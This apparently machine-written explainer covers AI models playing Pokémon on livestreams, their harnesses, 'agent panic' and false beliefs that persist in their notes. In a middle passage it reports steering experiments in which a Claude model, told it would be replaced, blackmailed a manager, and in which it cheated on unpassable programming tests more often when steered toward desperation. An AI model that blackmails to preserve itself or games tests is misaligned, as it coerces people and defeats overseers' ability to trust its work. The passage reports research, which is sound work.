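# Panic and confusion of language models playing Pokémon on livestreams

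## The Pokémon livestreams and how the agents play

Since February 2025, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, have played the early Pokémon games on public livestreams. A model receives a picture of the game and some data about it, writes out its reasoning, and chooses which buttons to press. A program sends those presses to the game, and the cycle repeats day and night for weeks or months. Viewers on Twitch, which hosts the streams, can read the reasoning beside the game screen as the model writes it. The genre began with Claude Plays Pokémon, by David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic, and Gemini Plays Pokémon, by Joel Zhang, a software engineer who does not work for Google, the maker of Gemini.

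The streams drew attention partly because the models failed in odd ways. Viewers, and Google in a technical report, described reasoning that got visibly worse when the model's team was close to defeat, false beliefs about the game that lasted for hours, and loops that went on for days or weeks. Some models concluded that the game was broken. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later. Understanding the failures requires knowing a little about the game and more about what information the model receives and retains while it plays.

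### Where the streams came from

Hershey helps Anthropic's customers build agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. He took up Pokémon Red as a side project in mid-2024, partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which more than a million people steered a single game by typing commands into the chat. He explains in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Early progress was tiny. It was a big deal when Claude got the player's character out of his house and found Professor Oak, who hands out the first Pokémon. Hershey tried again with each major model, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the results were good enough to put on a public stream.

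Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not been prepared for the game, but it knew some things from its general training, such as the names of the gym leaders and the order in which a player must beat them. Hershey could have programmed a route to the end, but he told Engadget that this would have tested only how well Claude follows instructions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 comparison of the two streams, points out that a small neural network had finished Pokémon Red that February after learning by trial and error on the game itself. It was still unclear how far a general-purpose model would get.

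Zhang began streaming on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes his first run as a development run, in which he could change the software around the model live whenever it ran into difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro became Champion on 2 May after 813 hours. Zhang then froze the software and started over. His About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), records a false start on 17 May and a reset on 22 May, so that Gemini would start at the same time as a relaunched Claude stream running Claude 4. This time he promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left the model hopelessly stuck, which he thought might take weeks to determine. The second run took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first.

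Sources disagree about how much help the first run received. Zhang says on his About page that he gave no specific hints, except to tell Gemini to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key, which a bug in the original game made necessary. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports another case, in which Zhang told the model to stay on one floor of a maze and solve it. The model left the floor anyway, but the instruction still went beyond a general improvement to the software. The run that began on 22 May is better evidence of how an agent behaves on its own.

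A freelance developer, Jonathan Verron, later built GPT Plays Pokémon for OpenAI's models. Zhang and Verron started their streams independently, but the AI companies eventually gave them some support, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026.

### What the game asks of a player

Pokémon Red and Blue are role-playing games for the Game Boy, a handheld console, and differ only in a few of the creatures that appear. The player walks a boy around a map, catches creatures called Pokémon, and uses a team of up to six to fight other teams. Eight gym leaders each award a badge. After earning the eighth, the player goes through Victory Road, a cave full of puzzles, and then faces four strong opponents in a row (the Elite Four) and the Champion. A player who beats the Champion enters the Hall of Fame, which is what "finishing the game" means on the streams.

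Each Pokémon has hit points, which measure how much damage it can still take. When they reach zero, it faints and cannot fight. Each of its moves has power points, which count how many more times the Pokémon can use it. Visiting a Pokémon Center, a free clinic found in most towns, restores both. If every Pokémon in the team faints, the player suffers a blackout. The player loses half their money and wakes up at a Pokémon Center with the team healed and all badges and items kept. A blackout is a moderate setback, but some of the models noticed that it also gets the player out of their current location.

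Dungeons are the caves and buildings where most of the difficulty lies. Wild Pokémon attack at random in the caves, so hit points and power points drain away while the player looks for the exit, and there is no Pokémon Center inside to restore them. A player can leave immediately by using DIG, a move that some Pokémon can learn and use repeatedly, or an ESCAPE ROPE, an item that works once. Either way, the player loses their position in the dungeon. In a cave with boulder puzzles, they may also have to solve the puzzles again, because boulders return to their starting places when the player leaves.

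Several dungeons will come up repeatedly:

- Mt. Moon is an early cave with several levels and many dead ends.
- Rocket Hideout has floors covered in spinner tiles, which send the player sliding in a fixed direction, and a lift that needs the LIFT KEY.
- Silph Co. is an office building of eleven floors whose inner doors open only with the CARD KEY.
- In the Safari Zone the player pays an entry fee and is thrown out after 500 steps.
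- The Pokémon Mansion on Cinnabar Island hides the SECRET KEY to the seventh gym behind barriers that open and close with switches.
- Victory Road requires the player to push boulders onto switches.

The player also needs certain moves to get around. CUT removes small trees that block the path, SURF crosses water, STRENGTH pushes boulders, FLASH lights up dark caves, and FLY returns the player to any town already visited. Google breaks getting such a move into four steps: find the item that teaches it, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, put that Pokémon in the team, and teach it the move. Any of these steps may take hours. To get FLASH in the first run, Gemini had to catch ten different Pokémon, walk back to find the man who hands over the item, catch a Pikachu in a forest, and swap it into the team at a computer terminal.

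### One step of play in Zhang's harness

A language model cannot press buttons, and its only memory from one reply to the next is the text it receives. A program called the harness sends it the state of the game, stores its notes, and turns its output into button presses. The model's context is what it can read at a given moment. Anything in neither the context nor the stored notes is lost to the model, even if it appeared clearly on screen an hour earlier.

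A step is one round of reading, reasoning and acting. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang describes how his harness runs a step. The program takes a screenshot from an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy) and reads facts such as the player's position and the team's condition from the game's memory. It lays a coordinate grid over the screenshot and sends everything to Gemini. Gemini reasons, then either replies with button presses or hands the problem to a specialised copy of itself. The program extracts the button presses from the reply, sends them to the emulator, waits for the game to react, and takes the next screenshot.

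The model can't see the game between screenshots. If the character walks into a tree halfway through a sequence of button presses, the model has to infer this afterwards from the character's unexpected position. Text from the game's memory helps a great deal with this. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the raw pixels of the screen, and Zhang had to translate the necessary information into text.

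The way the harness manages memory affects nearly everything that goes wrong later. It keeps each action in the context until about 100 turns have passed. Gemini then writes a summary that replaces the detailed record, and every 1,000 turns it compresses the accumulated summaries again. If the model discovers on turn 40 that a staircase leads nowhere, the full record of that discovery stays in the context until turn 100. After that, the discovery remains only if the model included it in the summary, and after turn 1,000 only if it also survives the compression of roughly ten summaries. Summaries can also carry errors forward. If the summary on turn 100 wrongly records that a door is locked, the model can no longer check the turns that would show the mistake.

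Gemini also keeps a list of goals, which it can change at any time. The list has a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus standing entries on contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. These goals help the agent stay on task despite gaps in its memory. For example, when it has just lost the details of the last 100 turns, it can still read that it is supposed to be looking for the LIFT KEY.

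Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini, which Zhang calls Guidance Gemini, reviews the play. The general term for this is a critic model. It reads the same context as the player, criticises the last 100 actions and tries to point out hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. Because the reviews overlap, most actions are reviewed about four times. The critic also writes a "walkthrough" of what to do next, but Zhang warns that this comes from the model's training and is often wrong or incomplete. The player and critic are the same model with different instructions, so they can make the same mistakes.

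The harness also builds a map as the character walks around. It records each uncovered tile with its type (ground, water, grass, a tree that CUT can remove, a spinner), the exits to other maps, and a counter of how many times the character has visited the tile. Unexplored parts stay hidden. Gemini receives all this as text, along with standing instructions to explore. At every step, the counter gives Gemini evidence when it is going in circles.

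The last two tools in the harness are also copies of Gemini with special instructions. The pathfinder receives the map and a destination, and must simulate a route-finding algorithm in its reasoning, without running code, and check the path against the map. It often reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produced routes of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. The boulder tool works through the boulder puzzles in Victory Road in the same way. Zhang added it late in the first run, when Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles by itself and was progressing slowly on the others. Google notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the instructions for both tools.

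### Claude's harness, and how both have changed

Hershey built a simpler system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet began streaming, it received a screenshot with an overlay marking the tiles it could walk on, and data from the game's memory: location, money, badges, items, and the team's hit points and power points. It had three tools: one to press buttons, one to edit a file of notes, and one to walk the character to any reachable tile on the current screen. The system kept no map of explored areas, so Claude had to record where it had been in its notes.

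The notes file was Claude's long-term memory, with headings for its current situation, progress, objectives and inventory. When the record of recent play grew too long, the harness prompted Claude to summarize it, cleared the record, and began a new one with the summary at the top. Another model then checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries and sent Claude its comments. For part of the stream, a "Critic Claude" also reviewed the gameplay, much as Guidance Gemini did.

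*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* lists the same parts for both harnesses of spring 2025: standing instructions, an annotated screenshot, data from the game's memory, stored text, help with finding the way, automatic summaries and a critic. The parts differed in how much they did. Gemini had far more detailed labels and a text map. Claude's walking tool was more dependable but could not reach past the edge of the screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map. Zhang himself attributed Gemini's greater progress to a better framework and asked viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark.

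Both harnesses changed over time. Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April 2025, more than two weeks into the first run. For the second run he also told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the series of Gemini runs as a process in which a person kept refining the harness while the model played. In later runs Zhang removed parts of the harness. Around March 2026 a Gemini model finished Blue without the text map or the ready-made pathfinder and boulder tools, though it could write its own programs to plan routes.

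Claude's harness also changed over time. Hershey removed the critic, some of the hints about what things on the screen look like, and much of the general advice. For Claude Opus 4.7, he added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that stores screenshots. He also allowed longer sequences of button presses in one step. Results from these streams therefore depend on both the model and the version of the harness in use at the time.

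### The runs and their results

The table lists the main runs up to mid-2026. The figures in its last column are hard to compare across runs. Google counts each sequence of button presses the agent sends to the game as one action, and warns that other streams define actions and steps differently. Hours also depend on how quickly a model produces its text. A person needs about 26 hours to finish the game.

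| Model | Game | Date | Outcome | Hours or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | from February 2025 | Unfinished after several runs and resets; three badges by April | about 215,000 actions in the run of April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1 | Blue | 28 March to 2 May 2025 | Finished; harness changed during play | 813 hours, over 100,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 2 | Blue | from 22 May 2025 | Finished; fixed harness | 406.5 hours |
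| GPT-5 | Red | 2025 | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | late 2025 | Finished, including the hidden last opponent | about 24,000 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | late 2025 to early 2026 | Reached Victory Road | about 200,000 steps or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | from February 2026 | Reached Victory Road, stuck there for months | about 30,000 steps to Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Finished | not comparable (longer sequences per step) |
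| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | announced June 2026 | Finished from screenshots alone, by Anthropic's account | none published |

The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the strongest evidence, with public streams, a full description of the harness and times to each milestone. The Claude runs on Red were also public, and viewers tracked the step counts. The figure for Opus 4.5 is the sum of only the long stretches that viewers recorded, so the true total is somewhat higher.

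Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes how he raced the two models on stream in *Crystal*, a later and longer game with sixteen badges. Gemini 3 Pro won, but the sources disagree about how far Gemini 2.5 Pro got. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* credits it with only four badges, whereas AIgazine reports that it finished the game after about 42,000 turns. The winner's total of 24,178 turns also comes from AIgazine, so it is best treated as approximate.

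The Fable 5 result is the hardest to judge. Anthropic announced that the model completed FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red with clearer graphics, from screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data. If that holds up, the newest models no longer need most of the apparatus described above. But *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, a blog post about an attempt to reproduce the run, points out that Anthropic published no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model succeeded in its only attempt or in one of fifty. The post also mentions VideoGameBench, a set of tests in which models play from raw screenshots in real time. The best models completed under one per cent of the material, but these tests are a good deal harsher than streamed Pokémon, where the game pauses while the model thinks.

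By January 2026, Zhang and Verron had moved their models on to sequels, while Opus 4.5 was still playing Red. There is less coverage of the original streams after Opus 4.7 finished in May, but similar streams have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) reports that a system called Jev entered the Hall of Fame in Pokémon Red on its own livestream on 23 September 2026. Jev picks from a list of options and writes no text, so it is not a language model, but Claude Opus 5 read the game log and reworded the options whenever Jev got stuck. The log of changes to the harness has 474 entries, including one for a closed entrance that Jev had walked into 53 times.

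## "Agent panic" in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the caves and mazes of Pokémon Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the pathfinder, a copy of itself that plans routes from the text map. Google reports that when the model's team was weak, it sometimes stopped using this tool while repeatedly reasoning that it needed to heal or get out. Google called this "agent panic", and news sites reported that a chatbot had panicked while playing a video game.

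The evidence for "agent panic" is weaker than the name suggests. Viewers repeatedly saw behavior that looked like panic, but it is much harder to tell whether the Pokémon's low health made the model reason worse. There are several competing explanations for why it might.

### What Google reported

In a single paragraph of an appendix, Google writes that Gemini got into various situations that caused it to "simulate" panic. For example, when its team was low on health or power points, the model's thoughts repeated that it had to heal the party immediately or escape from the dungeon with the move DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE. Its reasoning also got visibly worse, and for whole stretches of play it failed to use the pathfinder at all. Google says this happened often enough that members of the Twitch chat noticed when it was going on.

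Google's word "simulate" leaves open whether anything resembling fear occurred inside the model. Google says the situations caused the panicky text, but it makes a weaker claim about the reasoning. The panicky stretches appear "to correlate with a qualitatively observable degradation", meaning that people watching judged that panic and worse reasoning tended to occur together. Google does not say how many episodes there were, how long they lasted, or in which of the two runs they happened. It also doesn't say how often Gemini used the pathfinder when its team was healthy, so there is no baseline for the bad stretches.

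If Gemini forgets the pathfinder while trying to leave a cave, it loses the tool most likely to get it out. Google reports that Gemini often struggled in mazes where the goal looked close but reaching it required a long detour. The pathfinder solved one such maze, the spinner floor in Rocket Hideout, in one attempt when given it as a single problem.

The thoughts about healing, by contrast, are mostly correct. A weak team in a cave should heal, since a blackout costs half the player's money. Gemini could also respond sensibly to weakness. In one run it chose Charmander, a Fire-type Pokémon, and lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water types. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which are strong against Water, and won the rematch. Google lists this among the model's successes.

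Even not using the pathfinder can sometimes be reasonable. An agent that has decided to leave with DIG doesn't need a route, although leaving this way gives up its position in the dungeon. Failing to use the pathfinder would count as forgetting it only if the agent was walking through the cave and needed a route. Google's wording suggests that this happened, but Google doesn't describe any single episode in enough detail to check.

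The Twitch viewers watched for hundreds of hours, could read the model's reasoning, and had no part in writing Google's report, so their agreement makes it unlikely that Google based the claim on one odd incident. But viewers look more closely for mistakes when the model keeps announcing that it must escape, and they more easily miss the same mistakes when its Pokémon are at full health.

### How the headlines changed the claim

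News coverage left out most of Google's caution. TechCrunch's headline, *Google's Gemini panicked when playing Pokemon*, presents the panic as fact, though the article quotes the sentence containing "simulate". A subheading in Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI took over 800 hours to finish classic Pokemon game* says that Gemini "panics and keeps wanting to escape", but the text below it uses the phrase "simulate panic".

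NDTV changed Google's claims as well as the headline. It told readers that Gemini "resorts to panic", especially when a character is close to death, and that this panic causes its reasoning to decline. Google had claimed only a correlation. Pokémon in these games also faint rather than die, and the triggers Google described include running low on power points, which puts no Pokémon in immediate danger. Someone who read only NDTV would think Google had found that Gemini fears death and reasons worse because of it.

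*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post from the week the report came out, instead recommends the appendix as a case study in how hard it is to build a working agent. On that reading, a model that stops using an important tool is an engineering problem, regardless of how its reasoning sounds.

### Panic switching in 2024

*POKÉLLMON* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) described a language model as panicking in Pokémon before Google did, and called the behavior "panic switching". Its agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 to fight battles rather than explore a map. Each side had six randomly chosen Pokémon. On every turn, a program described the battle in text, and the model either attacked or swapped its current Pokémon for another. Swapping uses up the model's turn, so the opponent can attack the new Pokémon without being attacked itself.

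Hu and colleagues tested the agent against a bot that followed hand-written rules. Human players beat this bot in about 60% of their battles, while GPT-4 at first won only 26%. Feedback on the results of its previous moves raised this to 36%, and information about the strengths of each type and the effects of each move raised it to 58%.

Hu and colleagues then tried several ways of getting the model to choose an action, testing each over 100 battles. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote out an analysis before deciding. In what they call consistent action generation, the model generated three actions independently and the program took the most common one. In another method, the model proposed three options and picked the best itself.

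| How the model chose | Battles won | Share of actions that were switches | Switches made right after another switch | Switches made within two turns of another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58% | 17.05% | 6.21% | 22.98% |
| Chain of thought | 54% | 26.15% | 10.77% | 34.23% |
| Vote among three actions | 64% | 16.00% | 1.99% | 19.86% |
| Own pick of three options | 60% | 19.70% | 5.88% | 23.08% |

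With chain of thought, the model sometimes switched Pokémon repeatedly when it faced a powerful opponent. In one battle it switched on three consecutive turns, which let the opponent raise its attack to four times the normal level and then quickly defeat the whole team. Hu and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found what they considered panic. The model would describe how dangerous the opponent was and how weak its own Pokémon was, and conclude that it had to switch. They compared this to people overthinking under stress.

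The four-point difference in win rate between direct answers and chain of thought could easily be due to luck, since each method played 100 battles. The rise in switching is better supported, because each method made nearly 1,900 decisions or more. It is less clear that the model became more likely to dither, since an agent that switches more often will also make more switches in a row by chance. The share of switches that followed another switch was 0.36 times the overall switching rate for direct answers and only slightly higher, 0.41 times, for chain of thought. The table also averages over strong and weak opponents, so the evidence for a link to powerful opponents comes from the battles that Hu and colleagues examined individually.

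The evidence for voting is better. Voting cut the share of back-to-back switches by about two thirds compared with direct answers, even though the model switched almost as often overall. This makes sense because one odd choice loses to two ordinary ones. However, Hu and colleagues describe voting on actions, not on long chains of reasoning, so their result doesn't show that voting would steady a model that reasons at length before every move, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does. With voting and the added information, the agent won 49% of its online battles against human players on a public ladder.

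Like Gemini, GPT-4 wrote about a threat and then kept trying to get away from it. But GPT-4 was choosing bad moves in a battle, whereas Gemini, according to Google, stopped using a navigation tool. The 2024 experiment compared GPT-4's behaviour with a baseline, while Google reported no such comparison for Gemini.

### How healthy reasoning could look like panic

Without such a baseline, a drop in tool use can be misleading. Suppose someone counts how often the agent calls the pathfinder over 1,000 turns of play. In this hypothetical example, Gemini can use the tool on the map but not in battle, and it does so on a quarter of map turns, whatever the state of its team.

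| | Turns on the map | Turns in battle | Pathfinder calls | Calls as a share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal health | 600 | 200 | 150 | 18.75% |
| Low health | 80 | 120 | 20 | 10% |

In this example, the agent uses its tool only on the map, on 25% of its turns there, regardless of its health. It spends 75% of its turns on the map at normal health but only 40% at low health, so overall tool use falls from 18.75% to 10%. This drop could be mistaken for low health making the agent forget its tool.

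This is called confounding. A third factor, being in battle, is linked to low health, because Pokémon lose health in battles, and also prevents the agent from using the tool. In this example, the observer can easily correct for it by counting only turns on the map, which gives a rate of 25% in both rows.

Removing battles from the real runs would not be enough to show that low health worsens reasoning. Dungeons drain the team's health and also contain the hardest navigation problems, so reasoning will look worse there even if health makes no difference. Poor reasoning could also contribute to low health, because an agent that reasons badly in a cave wanders in circles, meets more wild Pokémon, and ends up with a weak team.

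Another complication is that the harness changed during the first run. Turns from before Zhang added the pathfinder can't show whether Gemini forgot it. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* also quotes him as saying that his interventions improved the model's overall decision-making and reasoning, so a count that pooled the whole first run would mix different versions of the agent. The second run is better evidence because its harness stayed the same.

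Agent panic may still be real. Viewers could see whether Gemini was in battle, and may well have taken that into account. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If Gemini spent a larger share of its low-health turns than its other turns in mazes, where it has more reason to call the pathfinder, its overall rate of pathfinder use could stay the same even if it used the tool less in any given maze when its health was low.

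### Crowding out by an urgent fact

If low health does make Gemini stop using its pathfinder tool, the simplest explanation is that the model gives too much weight to its team's health. Gemini reads the team's condition at every step. It can also write in its goals that it must heal, then read that goal again on the next turn. The information about the pathfinder is less recent. With so much text about healing in its context, Gemini may produce more text about healing.

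This explanation fits Google's description fairly well. It accounts for the repeated thoughts and the unused tool without assuming anything like an emotion. It also explains why an episode could last, because the health reading stays low until the team heals and Gemini's written goals stay in place until it changes them. Healing should end the episode if Gemini also updates its goals.

One problem with this explanation is that the pathfinder would help with the same urgent goal that supposedly keeps the model from using it. A player who wants to reach a Pokémon Center needs a route, so that goal should make the model more likely to use the tool. Perhaps DIG and ESCAPE ROPE come first because walkthroughs, which the model probably saw in training, recommend them for this situation. That is plausible, but it complicates the explanation.

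The Safari Zone is a rough comparison because its 500-step limit also creates urgency but has nothing to do with health. Google reports that Gemini planned routes across the area's four maps under this limit and obtained the two items it needed after 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. Urgency alone evidently did not stop it from planning. However, Google does not say how often Gemini called the pathfinder there, and needing 17 attempts does not suggest excellent planning.

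### Writing the part of a frightened player

Another explanation starts from how language models are trained. They first learn to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to write as a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares this assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the author. When developers haven't specified how the character should behave, the model draws on what it has learned about people.

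Accounts of someone stuck in a cave with a dying team contain a lot of alarm and little careful route planning. A model that continues such a story realistically may therefore write alarmed thoughts and then choose actions that fit them. Hu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for GPT-4, in which the model first wrote that the opponent was a serious threat and then chose its action based on that text. Switching increased with chain of thought, as expected if the written reasoning affects the choice. Crowding out could also explain the increase, because the same frightened-sounding text keeps attention on the threat.

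Gemini's second run might have helped to separate the two. Zhang told the model to act as a newcomer to the game, who would presumably be easier to frighten than an experienced player. If role-play caused the panic, the second run might have had more of it. Google does not compare panic between the runs, and a difference would be hard to interpret because the same instruction may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge of the game.

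Even if the model is only playing a frightened character, the impairment is the same for the person running the agent, because when the character forgets the pathfinder, so does the agent. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly argue that their own model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes that character also shapes what the model does.

### An internal state that resembles an emotion

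The explanation closest to the headlines is that low health puts the model into an internal state similar to fear that changes its behaviour. Text alone can't show whether this is true. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and change them to see what happens.

Sofroniew and colleagues did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations across each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

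To check that these vectors respond to meaning, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The vectors also responded to problems in the model's own work. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used. The "panicked" vector was active when an interface got stuck or data seemed contradictory.

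A shrinking token budget is similar to a shrinking supply of hit points. But a vector that responds to trouble might not affect the model's behavior, so the researchers added the vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering, and measured the result.

In one experiment, the model played a company's AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it away from "desperate" lowered it to 0%. Steering it away from "calm" produced blackmail in 66% of trials. These trials used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too easily identified the scenario as a test.

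Another experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when researchers steered it most strongly away from "desperate", and about 70% of the time when they steered it most strongly towards "desperate". Cheating was common when they suppressed "calm" and fell to about 10% when they strengthened it.

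These large effects make an internal explanation for Gemini's behaviour more plausible than it was in 2025. They also cast doubt on whether viewers can recognise panic by reading the model's text. When the researchers pushed the model towards "desperate" in one programming task, it cheated more often, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation. When they suppressed "calm", it wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. If Gemini works similarly, it could be in such a state without sounding frightened, and Twitch viewers would miss those episodes.

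Still, none of these experiments bears directly on agent panic. The researchers studied Claude, not Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they measured blackmail, cheating and flattery, not whether a model forgets a tool or plans a poor route. The results for one emotion also don't carry over to others. Making the model less nervous increased blackmail, so one can't assume that every fear-like state makes behaviour worse. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that Soligo and colleagues studied expressions of distress in Gemini models and in Gemma, another family of Google models. That work is closer to the right model, but it covers only expressions of distress, and Google also described the model forgetting a tool.

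It is also debatable whether the vectors are emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) argues that they look more like learned representations of emotional concepts. In people, the same emotion does not produce one consistent pattern of brain activity, so a consistent vector for fear is a strange reason to conclude that the model is afraid. More importantly, fear in people has lasting effects on attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. Goldenberg and Gross see no such effects in Claude, and think its emotion vectors affect what it writes in the same way as any other feature of the context.

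Agent panic is a good candidate for the narrowed attention that Goldenberg and Gross say language models lack. A model that stops using a helpful tool for as long as its team is in danger seems to have narrowed its attention. But crowding out would produce the same behavior, so evidence from inside the model would still be needed. Goldenberg and Gross infer from the network's fixed structure that its attention does not narrow, and they report no measurement of it. This inference has a gap, because the weight a language model gives to different parts of its context changes with the text, even though its structure is fixed while it runs.

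Sofroniew and colleagues agree with part of the criticism, since they found no lasting mood in Claude. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next bit of text, and an apparently steady emotional state may be the same concept activating repeatedly. If the same is true of Gemini, a long stretch of panic would be many short reactions to the same low health reading and notes. The researchers also think the vectors come from the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters. The role-play and internal explanations may therefore describe the same process at different levels.

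### A test that would settle it

The Tylenol experiment suggests a way to test whether health matters. A researcher could save many positions from a run, along with Gemini's full context at each one. For each position, they would make a copy that differs only in the team's health and power points. They would have to change these values in the game's memory, the screenshot, and any notes that mention them. Gemini would then continue from each version many times.

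All the positions should be on the map, where the pathfinder works, and far enough from the destination that planning a route is worthwhile. The destination should be the same in both versions, ideally a Pokémon Center beyond a stretch of maze, so that the tool is as useful for healing as for exploring. The agent should not have DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE, since it could then reasonably skip the route. To test both tool use and reasoning, the researcher would count how often Gemini calls the pathfinder over the next 25 turns or so and check the routes it plans itself for mistakes.

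If Gemini calls the pathfinder in 25% of the healthy continuations, such a test would usually need only about 250 continuations of each kind to detect a drop to 15% at low health. The continuations should start from many different positions, since results from one corridor might not apply elsewhere. Any difference would be caused by low health, because nothing else had changed. If there were no difference, the invented table above would be a fair picture of what happened on the stream.

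Further versions could then separate the explanations:

- To test for crowding out, the researcher could print a reminder of the pathfinder next to the health reading. They could also replace low health with an equally urgent but harmless limit, such as a maximum number of turns. If the reminder restores tool use, or the harmless limit reduces it, crowding out is probably responsible.
- To test for role-play, they could keep the facts and rewrite the alarmed sentences in the notes in a neutral tone, or tell the model to write as a calm expert. Google also lets users limit how much Gemini thinks before it answers, which would allow something like the comparison that Hu and colleagues made.
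- To test for an internal state, they would have to find a vector for panic in Gemini and steer with it while leaving the text alone. If a push towards panic made a model with a healthy team forget the pathfinder, and a push towards calm brought the tool back when the team was weak, this would be strong evidence.

Outside researchers could run the first two experiments with ordinary access to the model. Steering requires access to its activations, which Google does not offer for Gemini, so only Google or researchers working with its help could run that experiment. More than one explanation could also be true. For example, a reminder might restore half of the lost tool use, and a calmer tone the rest.

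### Whether later models show the pattern

It is not clear whether later models panic in the sense that Google described, since Google's paragraph on panic covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models have finished more difficult games, but this is little evidence of whether they panic, because Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue twice despite panicking.

The original sign of panic, that the model stopped using its pathfinder tool, has also become harder to look for. The Gemini model that finished Pokémon Blue around March 2026 had no ready-made pathfinder, and Claude never had the same tool. An observer would need a different measure, such as whether the model stops running its own route-planning program when its team is weak.

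The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 give some indirect hints. The final stage of its training made high-energy emotions, both positive and negative, less active and gloomy or reflective ones more active, which might make the model sound less panicky. But the "panicked" vector was still active in transcripts from its training when a search for a user's name returned nothing, and Claude wrote "Oh no!" before it continued. Claude was doing office work, not playing Pokémon, and the researchers do not report that it forgot any of its tools.

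To compare panic in old and new models, researchers would have to start them from the same saved positions with the same tools. On an ordinary stream, a better model gets lost less and fights fewer wild Pokémon, so its team is weak less often. Viewers would see less panic even if the model reacted to low health exactly as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

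## How a false belief enters the agent's notes and stays there

Some long failures began with a false statement, unlike agent panic, in which Gemini's context filled with mostly true statements about its weak team. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a guess, then spend hours believing it and making dumb decisions. He considered this an improvement because earlier models would go on like that forever.

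Google calls an especially bad form of this problem "context poisoning". False statements about the game spread through many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. Meanwhile, the model pursues irrelevant or impossible goals. It may also repeat plans that make no sense to a person. Google gives the example of entering and leaving a house to make a guard move away from an entrance.

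### From guess to fact

A made-up example shows how this can happen in Zhang's harness:

1. On turn 40, Gemini finds a locked door and reasons that the key is probably on the third floor.
2. It changes its primary goal to finding the key on the third floor, and leaves out the word "probably".
3. On turn 100, it writes in its summary that the key is on the third floor. The harness then clears the turns in which Gemini made the guess.
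4. By turn 150, Gemini has searched the third floor and found nothing. Its goals and its summary both place the key there, so it concludes that it missed a spot and searches again.

The guess now looks like two facts that agree with each other, but both come from one sentence on turn 40, which Gemini can no longer read. Mistakes in the list of goals are especially harmful. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* explains that the model can become fixated on a hallucination once it enters that list.

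Claude's notes file carries the same risk. Julian Bradshaw edited the post *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* from the notes of a friend who had watched much of the stream. The post compares Claude to a person who cannot form new memories and keeps track of life by writing everything down. Opus 4.5 could play about as well as a human when it had a good note, but one wrong assumption in a note could ruin its progress for days.

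Claude 3.7 Sonnet took plenty of notes but, according to Bradshaw, rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 consulted its notes far more reliably, which let it repeat routes it had already worked out. But a model that follows its notes more faithfully is presumably also more likely to follow the false ones.

### Knowledge of another game

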